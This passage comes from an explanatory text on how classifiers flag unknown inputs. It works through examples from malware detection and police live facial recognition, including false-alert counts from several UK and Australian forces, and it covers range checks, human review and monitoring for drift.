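In malware classification, an unknown class is usually a new family of malicious programs. Known families also change, and a system may reject the new versions. In *FARM* (2026), the system flagged 33.4% of one group of altered samples from known families and labelled the rest correctly. If the system in the example with 10,000 inputs flagged known inputs at that rate, it would flag almost 3,400 inputs in total, and fewer than 3% of those would be unknowns.

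Flagging a changed version of a known family can still be useful if an analyst wants to see it. *EGAMA-RC* (2026) treats signs of a new family as a reason to send the sample for further checks or to an analyst, since forcing a known label on it may be unsafe.

### Faces on a watchlist

When police compare passers-by with a watchlist, the known classes are the people on the list, and nearly everyone else is unknown. *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (Günther, Cruz and colleagues) distinguishes two groups of unknown people at an airport. Staff pass the cameras every day, so a developer can train on their photographs as known unknowns, while most passengers are unknown unknowns.

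The usual system raises an alert when similarity passes a threshold and it accepts the input as someone on the list, so a false alert is an accepted unknown. Günther and colleagues found that this threshold worked well when everyone was on the list but not when strangers appeared. A learned projection that separated the training identities was very good at rejecting the known unknowns, but not at rejecting people it had never seen. The Extreme Value Machine, applied to cosine distances, handled both groups about equally well.

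A longer list gives each person not on it more chances to be matched by mistake. According to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, the UK's National Physical Laboratory tested one system with a list of 18,000 images. The system recognized 89% of people on the list and raised a false alert for 0.017% of people not on it. If the comparisons were independent, that false alert rate would mean about one false match in every 100 million comparisons between a person and a single image.

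If 100,000 people walk past that system and ten are on the list, it raises about 9 correct alerts and 17 false ones. If 100 are on the list, it raises 89 correct alerts and still 17 false ones. British police guidance suggests that a false alert rate of around 1 in 1,000 is acceptable, which would mean about 100 false alerts in either crowd.

Reports from actual deployments show the same dependence on the crowd. The Western Australia figures come from Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, the British Transport Police figures from Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), and the Sussex figures from Biometric Update. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

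| Police force | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia | 905,000 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| British Transport Police | 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |
| Essex | 353,000 | 173 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Sussex | 180,000 | 61 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

London's Metropolitan Police had ten false alerts in more than three million scans over a year, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). That is 0.0003% per face, the same rate as the British Transport Police. But South East Londoner reports a 2025 false alert rate of 0.56% for the Metropolitan Police, evidently as a share of alerts rather than of faces scanned. The two forces had similar error rates for strangers but very different odds that an alert was right.

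Sussex Police called their system "100 percent" accurate. With 61 correct alerts and no false ones, up to 4.8% of future alerts could still be false. The Essex result is surprisingly good, since the laboratory's rate would produce about 60 false alerts in 353,000 scans. The threshold or the crowd may have differed from the laboratory test. Some errors may also have gone unnoticed, because 30 of the 173 alerts led to no intervention. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists one of eight alerts in Hammersmith as true but unconfirmed and gives a false alert rate of 0% for that day.

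None of these counts includes people on the list who walked past without an alert. Finding them requires a test in which the experimenters know who is in the crowd. In one such test, Cambridge University found that the Essex software correctly identified just over half of the people on the list.

An average over all faces can also hide differences between groups. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved black people. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. How surprising the imbalance is depends on the share of scanned faces that belonged to black people. If that share were half and every face were equally likely to cause a false alert, eight or more of the ten alerts would involve black people about 5% of the time. If the share were a fifth, this would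 happen less than 0.01% of the time.

### Checks on range and distance

A bounded rule is most useful against inputs that are far from anything the system should receive, such as corrupted files or readings from a broken sensor. If a program starts recording the duration of network connections in milliseconds instead of seconds, that feature becomes a thousand times larger, and an ordinary classifier may become more confident in its predictions. A check on the feature's permitted range catches the error. Range checks on raw inputs can also limit measurements that the features ignore, such as the third measurement in the earlier cylinder example.

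Separate limits on each feature are not enough, because an input can be within range on every feature and still be an unusual combination. In the four-animal example, the point (4, 4) is within the range of the training data on both features but is 4 units from the nearest photograph, so a distance check with a radius of 3.5 rejects it.

Both checks reduce coverage if they are too strict. Suppose a system has 100 independent features and accepts only values between the lowest and highest in 1,000 training examples. A new known input has a 2 in 1,001 chance of falling outside that range on any one feature, so across all 100 features the system would reject 18% of new known inputs. To avoid this, a developer would need to widen the limits or base them on what the sensor can physically produce.

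### Review, monitoring and safe defaults

Even after these checks, a system will accept some unknowns that resemble known classes. A human reviewer can catch some of them if there is other evidence to consult. Faces are especially hard to review because the software picks the most similar pair from thousands, which leaves the reviewer with few easy cases.

The Metropolitan Police say that a false alert has never led to an arrest, but South East Londoner reports that officers held one wrongly matched man for 30 minutes even though he showed them several identity documents. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes wrongful arrests in which police treated a possible match as grounds for arrest instead of a lead to investigate. In Western Australia, by contrast, a live alert alone is not grounds for arrest. Eurasia Review proposes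 asking what reliable evidence would connect the person to the offence without the software's suggestion.

Monitoring can show that the inputs have changed, but it may not show why. Many methods track the error rate, which requires correct labels. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that labels for malware usually arrive late. An operator can track the share of flagged inputs without labels. In the example with 10,000 inputs, this share would rise from 5.85% to 6.7% if unknowns became twice as common, but a drop in coverage from 95% to 94.1% would have the same effect. Someone has to inspect the flagged inputs to tell a new class from a change in a familiar one.

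Reviewers also need to inspect some accepted inputs, because the system never flags an unknown class that it always accepts. In the same example, about one accepted input in 940 is unknown. A reviewer would need to check about 2,800 randomly chosen accepted inputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one unknown. Checking the inputs closest to the threshold may find unknowns faster, but it will miss a class that very closely resembles a known one.

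The operator also has to decide what happens to a rejected input until someone reviews it. A watchlist system can let the person pass. An intrusion detector with 95% coverage would cut off 5% of legitimate traffic if it blocked every flagged connection, so it might instead hold only those that could cause serious damage and allow the rest. The choice also depends on how many inputs the staff can review. At five minutes each, the 585 flagged inputs would take about 49 hours.

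Erlygin and colleagues also mention obtaining a second sample when a decision is unreliable. This can help when the first photograph was blurred. But if the system accepts an input when either sample passes, an unknown also gets two chances to be accepted. With the rates in the example and independent errors, coverage rises from 95% to 99.75%, while the share of unknowns accepted rises from 10% to 19%.
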